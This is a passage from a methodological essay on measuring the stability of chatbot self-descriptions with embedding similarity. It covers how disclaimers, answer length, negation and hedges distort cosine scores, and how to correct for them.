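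The comparison closest to the register of AI assistants comes from *emb-diversity* (Su, Velayuthan and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a tool for measuring how varied a set of texts is. To demonstrate the tool, the paper compares about 800 essays by people with about 800 by language models on the same topics, using two encoders to measure the mean distance between pairs of essays.

| Encoder | Human essays | Model-written essays |
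|---|---|---|
| Style encoder | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Semantic encoder (all-mpnet-base) | 0.825 | 0.824 |

The style encoder shows that the models wrote in a far more uniform manner than people did. The semantic encoder shows practically no difference.

The model from earlier shows roughly how small the effect must be. If distance here means one minus the cosine, as it usually does, the human essays had a mean cosine of 0.175 under the semantic encoder. An extra shared part with a weight of just 5% would have raised the mean to about 0.216 for the model-written essays, but their actual mean was 0.176. This assumes that the two sets were equally varied in content. If the models' essays were more varied, that could have masked a tone effect. Human essays also share a register of their own, so the comparison measures only how much more uniform the models' register is.

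A third kind of evidence suggests a moderate effect. In *STYLEDISTANCE* (2024), Patel, Zhu and colleagues had GPT-4 write pairs of near-exact paraphrases that differ in one stylistic feature, such as formality, contractions or emojis. The average cosine similarity within a pair was 0.88 with the all-mpnet-base encoder. Adeola found an average of 0.79 with a different encoder and another collection of restyled texts.

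A chatbot that never varies its style avoids this loss, so up to 0.12 or 0.21 of its score could come from consistent style. These limits are generous, because restyling a sentence changes its words and sometimes its meaning. For example, Patel and colleagues' features include sarcasm and positive sentiment, and a sarcastic paraphrase hardly makes the same claim as the original.

Embeddings also seem to encode where a text came from. Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, found that a text's source or language can bias similarity scores, and that removing this information improved document comparison in every task they tried. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (2026) cites evidence that neural search systems favor text written by language models over comparable human text, and that particular directions in embedding space correlate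 with a text's source. If so, all chatbot self-descriptions share a small component because chatbots wrote them.

Disclaimers are therefore a bigger concern than tone. Semantic encoders learn to compare subjects and claims, and a disclaimer makes a claim. When the same claim appears in all twenty answers, the encoder should place them close together. Politeness and hedging have a weaker effect that varies between encoders and may be close to zero with all-mpnet-base.

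Sometimes a disclaimer is the answer to the question. When a chatbot is asked whether it has feelings, "As an AI, I don't have feelings" is its answer, and a researcher measuring stability should count it. The same sentence only raises the similarity score when the question is which subjects the chatbot handles best. Any method for removing stock wording therefore has to take the question into account.

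### Adding a disclaimer on purpose

A researcher can measure the effect of a disclaimer directly, using answers already collected:

1. Compute the raw score for the answers as they are.
2. Put one fixed disclaimer at the start of every answer, embed the new texts, and compute the score again.
3. As a control, go back to the original answers, add a different irrelevant sentence of about the same length to each one, and compute the score a third time.

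The disclaimer should be unrelated to the question. If the question is about feelings, it could be a reminder to check important information with a professional. Adding it doesn't change how much the answers agree about feelings, so a rise in the score at step 2 comes from the shared sentence. The control shows how much the score changes when the answers only get longer. The lengthened texts must also stay within the encoder's input limit.

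The formula for a template turns the result into a weight. Solving it for *w* gives

$$w = \frac{S' - S}{1 - S}$$

If the score rises from 0.60 to 0.68, the disclaimer has a weight of 0.2. The weight is more useful than the rise because it doesn't depend on how similar the answers were without the disclaimer. A rise from 0.90 to 0.92 is a quarter as large but implies the same weight.

The test is worth repeating with the disclaimer at the end, because many encoders give more weight to the beginning of a text. Lee and colleagues inserted meaningless placeholder text into documents and compared each document's embeddings before and after. The table shows their results for insertions equal to a fifth of the text, with encoders grouped by how they represent word order.

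If the inserted text is perpendicular to the original, the squared cosine between the old and new embeddings equals 1 − *w*. The last two columns use this to predict how a raw score of 0.60 would change if every answer received the same insertion.

| Method of tracking word order | Cosine with original, inserted at start | Cosine with original, inserted at end | 0.60 becomes (start) | 0.60 becomes (end) |
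|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute positions (such as E5-large) | 0.885 | 0.963 | 0.69 | 0.63 |
| Rotary positions (such as Nomic Embed) | 0.819 | 0.968 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| ALiBi (such as Jina v2) | 0.981 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.60 |

The predictions are rough because they are based on placeholder Latin, not English disclaimers. They also assume that unrelated texts have perpendicular embeddings, which is far from true with an encoder like E5-large. But they suggest that an opening disclaimer could raise the score by as much as 0.13 with one type of encoder and by almost nothing with another.

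Encoders give the opening of a text more weight whether or not it contains the main point. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the sentences in their documents, whichever sentence came first still received more weight. They suspect this is because developers usually cut off the ends of long texts during training, so encoders process more beginnings than endings.

*An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) reports the same pattern for a widely used OpenAI encoder. On one data set, the embedding of a full text had a cosine of 0.87 with the embedding of its opening segment, but only 0.73 with that of its final segment. Encoders built from chatbot-style language models may also overrate openings because they process each word using only the words before it. *Repetition Improves Language Model Embeddings* (2024) proposes that such encoders overestimate the similarity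 of sentences whose first halves match. Chatbots tend to put their disclaimers at the start.

Nobody seems to have published this test for self-descriptions. The nearest equivalent is a study of search in company reports, *Utilizing Metadata for Better Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yousuf, Xu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers split 25 annual reports from five technology companies into 4,490 passages and gave each a short header listing the company, year, form type and section. Passages from the same report became more similar, as the model predicts for texts that gain a common part. Passages from different reports became less similar because their headers differed.

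This helps a search engine. With an OpenAI encoder and broad questions, putting the header at the start of each passage raised the share of searches with a supporting passage in the top five results from 33% to 55%. Putting it at the end raised the share to 48%. The header helped because it identified the report each passage came from, though it added nothing to the passage's content.

The study does not show how large the effect would be for disclaimers, since its headers contained useful information and varied by section even within one report. The test on self-descriptions would need only two more runs of the encoder on texts the researcher already has.

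## How answer length changes the score

Adding a disclaimer to an answer also makes it longer, and length alone can change the similarity score. Chatbots differ a lot in how much they write. If one answers questions about itself in a sentence and another in three paragraphs, their scores may differ even if their claims are equally stable.

### The same comments at different lengths

The most direct evidence comes from Liu and Shu, who cut 20,000 Reddit comments of at least 150 words to their first 10, 20, 40, 80 and 150 words. At each length, they computed the average cosine similarity over all pairs of comments. The comments, authors and topics were the same at every length.

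With DeBERTa, a language model not trained to compare texts, the average similarity rose steadily from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. It rose even more with BGE, which was trained to compare texts, from 0.452 to 0.612. With all-mpnet-base, which was also trained for this, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 and showed no clear trend. Choosing an encoder trained to compare texts therefore reduces the effect of length in some cases but not in others.

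BGE's rise of 0.16 is larger than many of the differences that researchers interpret. Berg and colleagues, for example, report that sets of five adjectives had an average similarity of 0.657 when models had first attended to their own processing, against 0.587 to 0.628 in three control conditions. Length probably doesn't explain that result, because sets of five adjectives are all about the same length. A study of free-form answers that found equally small differences would have to rule out length as the cause.

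### How shrinking comments produced a false finding

Liu and Shu re-examined a result from an earlier study by Liu, who had reported that conservatives' comments in one political forum became more alike after December 2022, just after ChatGPT came out, while liberals' comments in another forum changed much less. The conservatives' average cosine under DeBERTa had been falling since 2019, but after December 2022 it was 0.0081 above the earlier trend.

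The conservatives' comments also got shorter, from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, and then stopped shrinking. Shorter comments score lower under DeBERTa, so the similarity score fell for three years and then leveled off. A straight line through the early years' scores continues downward, so the later flat scores looked like a rise by comparison.

To find out how much of the result came from length, Liu and Shu used a length-matched placebo. They replaced every comment with a random one of about the same length, which could come from any group, month or author. This kept each month's mix of short and long comments but removed everything else about what people had written. They then reran the original analysis, repeating the whole procedure fifty times. The conservatives' shift exceeded the liberals' by 0.0089 in the real comments and by an average of 0.0072 in the placebo,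 a gap 81% as large.

The replacements were still real comments, though, and people may write different kinds of things when they write briefly. To control for this, Liu and Shu set aside 8,000 comments of at least 200 words each for a simulation. For each group and month, they drew 1,000 comments from this pool and cut each one to the length of a real comment from that group and month. The simulated groups therefore had the same mix of subjects and authors, and differed only in comment length.

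| Encoder | Gap between groups, real comments | Gap between groups, simulation |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.0089 | 0.0069 |
| BGE-base | 0.0151 | 0.0144 |
| all-mpnet-base | 0.0031 | 0.0032 |

The simulation reproduced 78% of the gap under DeBERTa and nearly all of it under the other two encoders. All-mpnet had seemed almost immune to length because length changed its scores very little, but in this data nothing else changed them much either.

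Liu and Shu also sorted the comments into five bands by word count, computed the score within each band, and averaged the five results. With DeBERTa, the gap fell from about four standard deviations of the monthly score to about one, a gap that could easily be due to chance. With the other two encoders, it was close to zero.

The same error appears in a second data set, where answers grew longer instead of shorter. On two technical sites in the Stack Exchange network, DeBERTa scores rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release. Answers also grew from 103 to 109 words on one site and from 95 to 110 on the other, and the placebo reproduced the whole rise in scores. Without the placebo, a researcher could have wrongly reported that AI was making the answers more uniform.

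On this material, DeBERTa scores again rose with length, but all-mpnet scores fell with length up to about 40 words, and BGE scores, which had risen the most on Reddit, hardly changed. A researcher therefore can't assume that an encoder's length bias will have the same direction on a new set of texts.

Liu and Shu examined 31 studies that use embedding similarity to measure how alike texts are, and rated ten of them as having medium or higher exposure to this error. The rating means that the conditions for the error are present, though the results may still be right. Most of the exposed studies compare different periods, including one that compares successive releases of language models. As far as Liu and Shu could verify, none of the twelve studies that compare periods adjusts its score for length.

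Fourteen studies used a sentence encoder or a commercial embedding service to compare texts from a single period, and Liu and Shu rated none of them as exposed. This is fairly reassuring for researchers who collect all their self-descriptions at once, but less so if the models they compare write answers of very different lengths.

### Why longer texts crowd together

The raw score is almost exactly the squared length of the average embedding, so it rises when the embeddings move towards their common direction. Longer comments lie closer to that direction. Liu and Shu computed each comment's cosine with the average direction of the whole collection and found that it correlated with the logarithm of the comment's length at 0.52 under DeBERTa and 0.60 under BGE. Under all-mpnet, the length signal is mostly in other directions, which contribute little to the score.

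Averaging is a likely cause, because most encoders average the vectors of a text's pieces. Suppose each sentence has a vector of length one. A share *s* of its squared length is common to all sentences, and the rest is particular to that sentence and unrelated to the others. When the encoder averages *k* sentences, the common part keeps its size, but the particular parts partly cancel, and their squared length shrinks from 1 − *s* to (1 − *s*)/*k*. The weight of the common part in the text's embedding is then

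$$a^2 = \frac{s}{s + (1-s)/k}$$

With *s* = 0.2, the weight is 0.20 for one sentence, 0.56 for five and 0.71 for ten. Two texts that share only the common part have a cosine equal to this weight, so unrelated ten-sentence texts would score 0.71 and unrelated single sentences 0.20.

The cancellation happens only if the sentences differ. A text that repeats one sentence ten times has the same average as the sentence itself, so its weight stays at 0.20.

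Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, argue that this is the main cause of the crowding and that length as such matters much less. "Pooling" is their term for the averaging, and "semantic shift" is how far the meaning moves through a text. They measure semantic shift by multiplying the sum of the distances between neighboring sentences by the average distance between all pairs of sentences. They also prove a general version of the averaging result: averaging each vector in a set with *k* others drawn at random from it should bring the vectors closer together, and a larger *k* brings them closer still.

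In their main experiment, Gao and colleagues lengthened single sentences into passages in three ways. They repeated the sentence, added the sentences that followed it in the original text, or added random sentences from the same collection. Going from one sentence to ten raised the average similarity with all three methods. But on abstracts of scientific papers, with the encoder BGE-large, adding random sentences raised it about three times as much as repetition did, and adding the following sentences fell in between. They found the same order with E5-large and all-mpnet, and on the text of *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*.

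An earlier paper, *Length-Induced Embedding Collapse in Transformer-based Models* (2024), attributes the effect of length to attention, the mechanism an encoder uses to mix information between words. It argues that attention smooths away more of a text's distinctive features as the text gets longer. Gao and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete because lengthening a text by repetition has a far milder effect than adding the same length in random sentences.

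This dispute matters less for chatbot answers, because chatbots rarely lengthen an answer by repeating one sentence. They add points, caveats and examples, which is the kind of lengthening that had the larger effect. Liu and Shu's results also fit the averaging account, because the first 150 words of a comment contain more material than the first 10. If that account is right, a long self-description that keeps restating one denial should gain less from its length than one that covers many subjects.

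### Findings that seem to conflict

With some encoders, merely repeating a text can change similarity scores substantially. In *Length is a Curse and a Blessing for Document-level Semantics*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a small encoder on pairs of questions, nearly all of them under 30 tokens long. It gave "what is NLP?" and "what is computer vision?" a cosine of 0.06. When they repeated each question 100 times, the cosine rose to 0.42. Without this training, repetition tended to lower the same network's scores. Xiao and colleagues conclude that contrastive training spreads embeddings out only for texts within the range of lengths in the training data. An encoder trained on single sentences could therefore work well on one-line denials but place three-paragraph answers too close together.

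Foland (2025), in *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization*, concluded that length alone was unlikely to change cosine similarity much. He had a language model write eight paraphrases, some concise and some wordy, of each of 490 short paragraphs. He embedded them with all-MiniLM-L6 and checked whether any embedding coordinate correlated with the paraphrase's length relative to the original. No correlation exceeded 0.45, and the correlations averaged about zero.

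His figures are less reassuring than that conclusion. The correlations had a standard deviation of about 0.2, but with 4,410 texts it would be only about 0.015 if length were unrelated to every coordinate. Many coordinates therefore seem to contain a little information about length, and small contributions from hundreds of them can add up in a cosine.

Foland's result and Liu and Shu's can both be right. Foland's encoder gives random pairs scores near 0, so its embeddings have little in common for length to magnify. His paragraphs mostly had 40 to 100 words, a much narrower range than 10 to 150. A wordy paraphrase also adds words without adding claims, so it is more like repetition than like the random passages. He also compared each paragraph with its own paraphrases, and those cosines were typically above 0.9, which left them little room to rise.

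### Longer and shorter self-descriptions

A chatbot's score can change with the length of its answers, which depends on both the model and the prompt. In *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash*, prompts that asked for a particular style of reasoning lengthened GPT-5's average answer by about 63%, to 2,580 tokens, and Gemini's by about 26%, to 1,041. Any comparison between the plain and reworded questions is therefore also a comparison between shorter and longer answers. The effect on the main scores may have been small, since the main encoder probably processed only the start of each answer.

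Length also can't explain every gap between models' scores. GPT-5's answers to the plain questions were about twice as long as Gemini's, but they scored lower. If the encoder favored longer texts, that bias would have narrowed the gap.

If answers get shorter or longer as temperature rises, some of the change in the score may come from their length.

Variation in length among one model's answers can also affect its score. Foland found that similarity was consistently high for paraphrases close to the original length but dropped when the lengths were very different. A chatbot that alternates between one line and three paragraphs could therefore look less stable than one that always writes a paragraph. But not every pair with very different lengths scores low. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) gives an example of two answers that differ substantially in length,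 layout and content and still have a cosine of 0.852 under a large recent encoder.

Part of the length effect is real, because longer answers have more claims in common. Suppose there are twelve points that a chatbot might make about itself, all equally likely. If every answer makes two of them, any one of those points has a one-in-six chance of appearing in the next answer. If every answer makes ten, the chance is five in six. Correcting for length removes this overlap along with the encoder's bias, which is reasonable when comparing how variable two models are for a given amount of text, but a mistake when estimating how likely a user is to see the same claims twice.

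### A gap that disappears within length bands

Suppose two models each give twenty answers to a question. Model A writes sixteen long answers and four short ones, while model B writes four long and sixteen short. For both models, the average cosine similarity is 0.70 for pairs of long answers, 0.50 for pairs of short answers, and 0.60 for mixed pairs.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Long–long pairs (0.70) | 120 | 6 |
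| Short–short pairs (0.50) | 6 | 120 |
| Mixed pairs (0.60) | 64 | 64 |
| Raw score, all pairs | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Average of the long and short bands | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Within each length band, the two models have identical scores. Model A looks clearly more stable in the raw scores only because it writes more long answers. If the encoder had scored long answers at 0.50 and short ones at 0.70, model B would have looked more stable by the same margin.

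### Correcting for length

A researcher can check for this problem, and reduce it, with answers already collected:

1. Plot the score against length. For each answer, compute the average cosine with the other answers to the same question, and plot it against the word count. Then cut a set of long answers to several lengths and recompute the score, to see which way the encoder's bias runs on this material.
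2. Compare within length bands. Use the same cut-offs for every model, score only pairs in which both answers fall in the same band, and give each band equal weight.
3. Run the length-matched placebo. Replace each answer with a random answer to a different question, of nearly the same length and from any of the models. Recompute each model's score, repeat this fifty times, and compare the average gap between the models with the real one.
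4. Cap the length. Cut every answer to the same number of words before embedding it, or collect new answers with a prompt that asks for a fixed length.

The plot takes almost no effort to make, but it can't separate the encoder's bias from a real tendency for longer answers to share more claims. Subtracting the average embedding can't replace the other steps, since it left a length effect of its own in Liu and Shu's data.

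Length bands need many answers. Liu and Shu used five bands and required at least five comments in each, which was easy with up to 3,000 comments per group and month. Splitting twenty answers evenly into five bands leaves only 30 of the 190 pairs within the same band. Two or three bands and fifty or more answers would be more realistic for self-descriptions. In the example above, model A's short band has only six pairs, so real data would not match so neatly.

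Comparing answers only within length bands also discards every comparison between a short answer and a long one. A chatbot might deny having feelings in short answers but allow for the possibility in long ones. Each band would then look stable, because only the discarded pairs would show the contradiction. If one model's shortest answer is longer than another's longest, the two models can't be compared within any band.

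The placebo keeps all the answers and needs no new embeddings. If the placebo gap between models A and B also came to about 0.12, length could account for the whole difference. But if only one model ever writes more than 300 words, all the long replacements will come from that model and contain its stock phrases, so the placebo gap will include the effect of those phrases as well as the effect of length. Where there are enough answers, drawing equal numbers of replacements from each model at every length avoids this problem.

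Capping answer length is the simplest correction, but it can distort the score the most. It can delete the claims that differ and keep the shared opening disclaimer, as a low token limit can, which would raise the score. Asking for answers of about 100 words avoids cutting them off partway, but it changes the behavior under study. A chatbot that normally hedges for three paragraphs may give a plain "no" when it has room for only a few sentences, and the score will then reflect these short answers rather than the ones users usually get.

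## When contradictory answers score as similar

Two answers can get a high similarity score even when they contradict each other. "I have preferences" and "I do not have preferences" have the same subject and nearly the same words, and in most encoders these similarities affect the embeddings much more than the word "not" does. Removing disclaimers or matching lengths doesn't help, because neither sentence contains a disclaimer and they are almost equally long.

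Suppose a chatbot answers a question about its preferences ten times, claiming to have them in five answers and denying it in the other five. Two answers on the same side have a cosine of 0.95, and two on opposite sides have a cosine of 0.90. There are 20 same-side pairs and 25 opposite pairs, so the raw score is (20 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.90)/45, or 0.92. That looks very stable, even though the answers are evenly split between claiming preferences and denying them.

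If *k* of *n* answers affirm and the rest deny, the raw score is

$$S = c_{\text{same}} - (c_{\text{same}} - c_{\text{opp}})\,\frac{2k(n-k)}{n(n-1)}$$

The fraction is the share of pairs of answers that are on opposite sides. With ten or more answers it is at most 0.56, so the score drops by only about half the difference between the two cosines, even when the answers split evenly.

| Answers affirming and denying | Raw score | Pairs with the same position |
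|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 0.95 | 100% |
| 9 and 1 | 0.94 | 80% |
| 7 and 3 | 0.93 | 53% |
| 5 and 5 | 0.92 | 44% |

A second chatbot that denied having preferences all ten times, but in more varied words, might score 0.88 and look less stable than the first.

### Why the subject outweighs the position

Encoders probably score contradictory answers as similar because of how they are trained. In contrastive training, most of the mismatched texts are about a different subject, so an encoder can usually find the right match from the subject alone. Truong, Verspoor and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations*, point to an earlier cause. Language models learn what words mean from the words around them, and opposites tend to appear in the same contexts.

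Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, tested eight general-purpose encoders and two baselines on negated sentences. The encoders often scored a sentence and its negation as highly similar, in one example more similar than the sentence and its paraphrase. Cao notes that tasks differ in how much topic and negation matter. An encoder that sorts news by subject should keep "the vaccine is safe" close to "the vaccine is not safe". The same behavior is dangerous in medicine, and *Evaluating Open-Weight Large Language Models for Structured Data Extraction* (2025) warns that "Evidence of tumour" and "No evidence of tumour" can score as highly similar.

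Larger encoders have the problem too. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (Sparacino, Toni and Dejl, 2026) used encoders to search for arguments that support or attack a given claim. With Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which has eight billion parameters, 39.7% of the arguments returned were about the right claim but on the wrong side. Ignoring the requested side would give about 50% if both sides had equally many arguments. Deleting a single word such as "supporting" or "attacking" from the search request raised the cosine with wrong-side arguments by an average of only 0.036.

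NevIR, a benchmark for search engines, shows the same weakness. Each item has two queries that differ by a negation and two documents, one correct for each query. An encoder passes only if it ranks the right document first both times. Random guessing would pass 25% of items, but an encoder that ignored negation would pass none, since it would rank the same document first for both queries. All-mpnet-base passed 8% in Truong and colleagues' tests. *NSFL* (2026), which proposes a way to add logical operators to existing encoders, reports 25.6% for BGE-Large. BGE-Large got 61% of the individual queries right. Together, the two figures imply that it ranked the same document first for both queries in about 71% of items, compared with 50% for random guessing.

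The embeddings do contain the negation, but plain cosine similarity gives it very little weight. *NSFL* doubles a document's score for the negated query and subtracts its score for the plain one, which amplifies the small difference that the negation made. With this rule, BGE-Large passed 50.8% of items.

### Reversals that share more words than paraphrases

Some software for AI agents uses cosine similarity to decide whether two texts mean the same thing. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited one such check, which compares a rewritten instruction with the original and flags the rewrite if their cosine falls below 0.60. The check caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, and the lowest cosine among them was 0.832. When "withhold the study drug" was changed to "administer the study drug" in a safety instruction, the two versions had a cosine of 0.96.

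A stricter threshold would not have fixed the check, because the 15 faithful rewrites scored between 0.869 and 0.993, much the same range as the harmful ones. Even with a threshold tuned on the test data, the check would have been right at most 58% of the time, with faithful and harmful rewrites weighted equally.

Frias traces this to how people write. People can usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but restating it faithfully can mean replacing nearly every word. In his texts, a typical reversal had a word overlap of about 0.72 with the original, while a full restatement had only 0.06. An encoder that responds mainly to wording will therefore place the reversal closer to the original than the restatement.

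To separate wording from meaning, Frias built 80 pairs with four kinds of variant for each original sentence: same meaning in similar words, same meaning in different words, opposite meaning in similar words, and opposite meaning in different words. He tested nine set-ups based on seven encoders. For each, he measured the probability that a randomly chosen agreeing pair scores higher than a randomly chosen contradictory one, with 0.5 being chance level.

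When he compared reversals in similar words with restatements in different words, every contradictory pair scored above every agreeing pair in 13 of 18 tests, so the chance of an agreeing pair scoring higher was exactly 0. When he compared only pairs with similar amounts of word overlap, that chance ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. On the most direct comparison, between complete reversals and paraphrases with equally high overlap, the two best encoders reached 0.79 to 0.90, while the encoder in the audited system stayed close to 0.5.

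Embeddings can represent negation to some extent, and a careless test can make them look worse than they are. But real answers may resemble the careless test. One chatbot may use the same template for "I have preferences" and "I have no preferences", so its contradictory answers are worded similarly. Another may deny having preferences in many different ways, so its answers agree but are worded differently. Other contradictory answers will differ in wording as much as agreeing ones do, which makes it easier for the encoder to separate contradiction from agreement.

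Frias's set has only ten pairs of each kind per task. One language model wrote the pairs, which are short software and clinical instructions, and one annotator labeled them. The exact figures may not apply to paragraphs about a chatbot's inner life, but the difference in word overlap should, since adding "not" is a small edit in any text.

Two obvious repairs also failed. Frias used his 80 pairs to fit a rule that accounted for word overlap, then tested it on the audit's two sets of rewritten instructions. It was right 75% of the time on the set written within his project but only 53% of the time on the set from a separate writing session. Entailment classifiers, which judge whether one text follows from or contradicts another, generally match human ratings better than cosine similarity does, but the one he tried dropped from 0.83 to 0.53 on the separately written texts.

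### Training encoders on negation

Truong and colleagues retrained all-mpnet-base to make its embeddings reflect negation. They used GPT-3.5 to write four negations and two hedged versions of about 31,000 sentences each. The negations included "not", "no", prefixes such as "un-", and opposites such as "grounded" for "flying". Contrastive training then moved each sentence's embedding closer to those of its hedged versions and further from those of its negations.

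| Test (scores out of 100) | all-mpnet-base | After training |
|---|---|---|
| NevIR | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Average of four negation benchmarks | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Rating sentence similarity | 80.3 | 77.5 |
| Average of 56 general data sets | 58.8 | 57.1 |

This is a large improvement for a small loss in general performance, but the retrained encoder still failed most NevIR items. Using it in a study of self-descriptions would reduce the problem but not remove it.

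Cao's method gives more weight to the embedding coordinates that carry negation, without changing the encoder. It deliberately applies the kind of rescaling shown in the earlier film example. If an affirmation and a denial had the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), tripling the second coordinate would lower their cosine from 0.8 to 0. The re-weighting improved results on simple and complex negation tests. Because re-weighting is a separate step, a researcher could use one set of weights to find answers on the same subject and another to compare their positions.

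Training an encoder to separate opposing positions can make it worse at distinguishing subjects. After Sparacino and colleagues trained Qwen3-Embedding-8B on arguments from opposing sides, the share of results that argued the wrong side fell from 39.7% to 2%. But on another data set, the share that argued the requested side of the wrong claim rose from 5.6% to 12.9%. Including mismatched topics in the training examples partly reversed this loss. The loss should matter less for repeated answers to one question, since they all have the same subject. It would still matter if the encoder also became worse at distinguishing a preference for creative work from a preference for short tasks.

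### Hedged answers

Chatbots often give answers that are neither a yes nor a no. "I may have preferences" leans towards yes, while "I cannot know whether I have preferences" leans neither way. A measure of stability should place the first closer to an affirmation than to a denial, and the second about equally far from both.

Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, measured how far hedges move an embedding. The study is about AI agents that store rumors as facts, and one test compares versions of the claim that a user called Alice has administrator access. With the encoder BGE-small, the cosines with "Alice's clearance is admin" were:

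| Version of the claim | Cosine |
|---|---|
| With "might" or "reportedly" | 0.92 |
| With "probably" | 0.91 |
| Confident paraphrase | 0.90 |
| With "rumor has it" | 0.87 |
| A different access level | 0.86 |
| Negation | 0.78 |
| With a note that nobody ever verified it | 0.73 |
| Unrelated sentence | 0.52 |

The encoder placed claims hedged with "might" or "probably" slightly closer to the flat claim than an unhedged paraphrase. The claim with a note marking it as unverified was farther away than the outright denial, perhaps because the note added several words. By analogy, a chatbot that alternates between "I have preferences" and "I might have preferences" could score as if it had only reworded one claim. As with negation, the embeddings do contain information about the difference. A simple classifier that Kwon trained on them separated hedged from confident claims perfectly, even for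 names it had not seen in training.

A change in the strength of a claim can be harder to detect than a plain negation. In Frias's audit, one of the worst results came from rewrites that changed "must" to "should". The chance that a faithful rewrite scored above one of these rewrites was 0 in one set of texts and 0.125 in the other, compared with about 0.44 for negations.

Such changes affect the similarity score even less when the text is long. Kersting, Castelli and colleagues (2026), in *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, give the example of a 44-word sentence about research grants. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, and changing it to "may not be available" gave 0.98. The reversal scored higher than the change of emphasis, possibly because it added one word instead of two.

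The retraining by Truong and colleagues helped the model distinguish some statements that differ in strength. Before retraining, all-mpnet-base gave "Global warming is real" a cosine similarity of 0.81 with "Global warming is a hoax", 0.78 with a sentence saying there is no doubt that it is real, and 0.72 with a sentence saying there is not enough evidence. After retraining, the "no doubt" sentence scored highest (0.85), followed by the "not enough evidence" sentence (0.58) and the "hoax" sentence (0.39), as a reader would expect.

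But this training treats every hedged sentence as a match for the affirmative one. That is reasonable for "probably", but the list of hedges that the researchers gave GPT-3.5 also included "not sure" and "no idea". The training could therefore pull "I'm not sure I have preferences" towards "I have preferences". This would be a serious error for self-descriptions, because "I don't know" would count as a yes. One of the four negation benchmarks includes hedged statements and also scores them as full matches. Even on that benchmark, adding the hedged examples to the negated ones lowered the encoder's correlation with the labels from 0.53 to 0.47.

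### Testing an encoder on the study's own questions

A researcher can find out whether an encoder registers the positions in a particular study by writing minimal pairs, which are sentences that differ in as little as possible apart from the feature under test. For a question about preferences, the original might be "I have preferences about the tasks I am given." The variants should include both similar and different wording, for the reason that Frias found:

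| | Similar words | Different words |
|---|---|---|
| Same position | I have preferences about the tasks I receive. | Some kinds of work appeal to me more than others. |
| Opposite position | I have no preferences about the tasks I am given. | Every kind of work is the same to me. |
| Hedged | I may have preferences about the tasks I am given. | I cannot know whether some work appeals to me more. |

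The test then takes four steps:

1. Write about ten originals for each question, based on sentences from the collected answers, with the variants for each. Someone who did not choose the encoder should write or at least check them, since Frias's repair seemed to work on his own project's texts but failed on separately written ones.
2. Embed them with the same encoder and settings as the main study, and compute each variant's cosine with its original.
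3. Within each column, count how often the paraphrase scores above the reversal. An encoder that guessed would get at least nine out of ten right only about 1% of the time.
4. Compare the paraphrase in different words with the reversal in similar words. This is the hardest case, and the one most likely to make a consistent chatbot look unstable.

If paraphrases don't score above reversals at step 3, the encoder can't measure the stability of the chatbot's position on that question. If the encoder passes step 3 but fails step 4, its scores reflect the position but depend more on wording. Those scores are safe to interpret only when the answers vary in wording to a similar degree.

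The size of the gap matters as well as the order. If paraphrases average 0.95 and reversals 0.90, the encoder passes, but by the formula at the start of this section, a complete split would lower the raw score by less than 0.03. Ordinary variation in wording could easily hide a drop that small. Repeating the test inside full answers, changing only the sentence that states the position, is also worthwhile because an encoder that detects a reversal in one line may miss it in three paragraphs.

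### Counting the positions

The simplest measure to report alongside the similarity score is a count of how many answers affirm, deny or express uncertainty. In the opening example, the counts would be five, five and zero, an even split despite a similarity score of 0.92. The share of pairs of answers that take the same position, 44% in that example, summarizes the counts in one number.

Someone has to read the answers to make the tally, because keyword lists are unreliable. *When Certainty Is an Artifact* (2026) examined 547 sentences that a list of words such as "always", "never" and "absolutely" had marked as highly certain. A language model classed 41% of them as hedged or neutral. One speaker said he could be "never absolutely totally confident", which contains three of the list's words for certainty but expresses doubt. A keyword search for "I have feelings" would also count "I can't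 say that I have feelings" as a yes.

The "uncertain" category is also coarse. In *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), five people rated how much confidence various sentences express, from 0 to 100. They rated a sentence beginning "I cannot confirm" between 25 and 45, and one containing "If I recall correctly, it might have been" between 45 and 65. When a chatbot hedges often, separate categories for "leans yes", "leans no" and "cannot know" would distinguish such answers, though readers will disagree about how to classify more of them.

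## Comparing only the parts that carry content

A researcher who suspects that stock wording is inflating a similarity score can remove that wording before embedding the answers. This leaves a content-only span, the part of an answer that carries its specific claims. Methods range from deleting a few known phrases to rewriting every answer, and those that change more of the text can introduce more errors.

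### Five ways to remove stock wording

Suppose a researcher asks a chatbot "Do you have feelings?" in twenty fresh conversations. One of the answers is:

> That's a fascinating question! As an AI, I don't have feelings. Some topics, such as poetry, do seem to draw me in more than others, but I can't tell whether that amounts to a preference. Let me know if you'd like to explore this further!

The table shows roughly what each method would leave.

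| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Delete listed phrases | I don't have feelings. Some topics, such as poetry, do seem to draw me in more than others, but I can't tell whether that amounts to a preference. |
| Delete words found in at least half the answers | fascinating some topics such poetry seem draw more others tell amounts preference explore further |
| Mask spans | [opening] [disclaimer] Some topics, such as [example], do seem to draw me in more than others, but I can't tell whether that amounts to a preference. [offer] |
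| Extract keywords | drawn to some topics; poetry; preference |
| Rewrite as claims | The system does not have feelings. Some topics attract the system more than others. Poetry is one of them. The system does not know whether this is a preference. |

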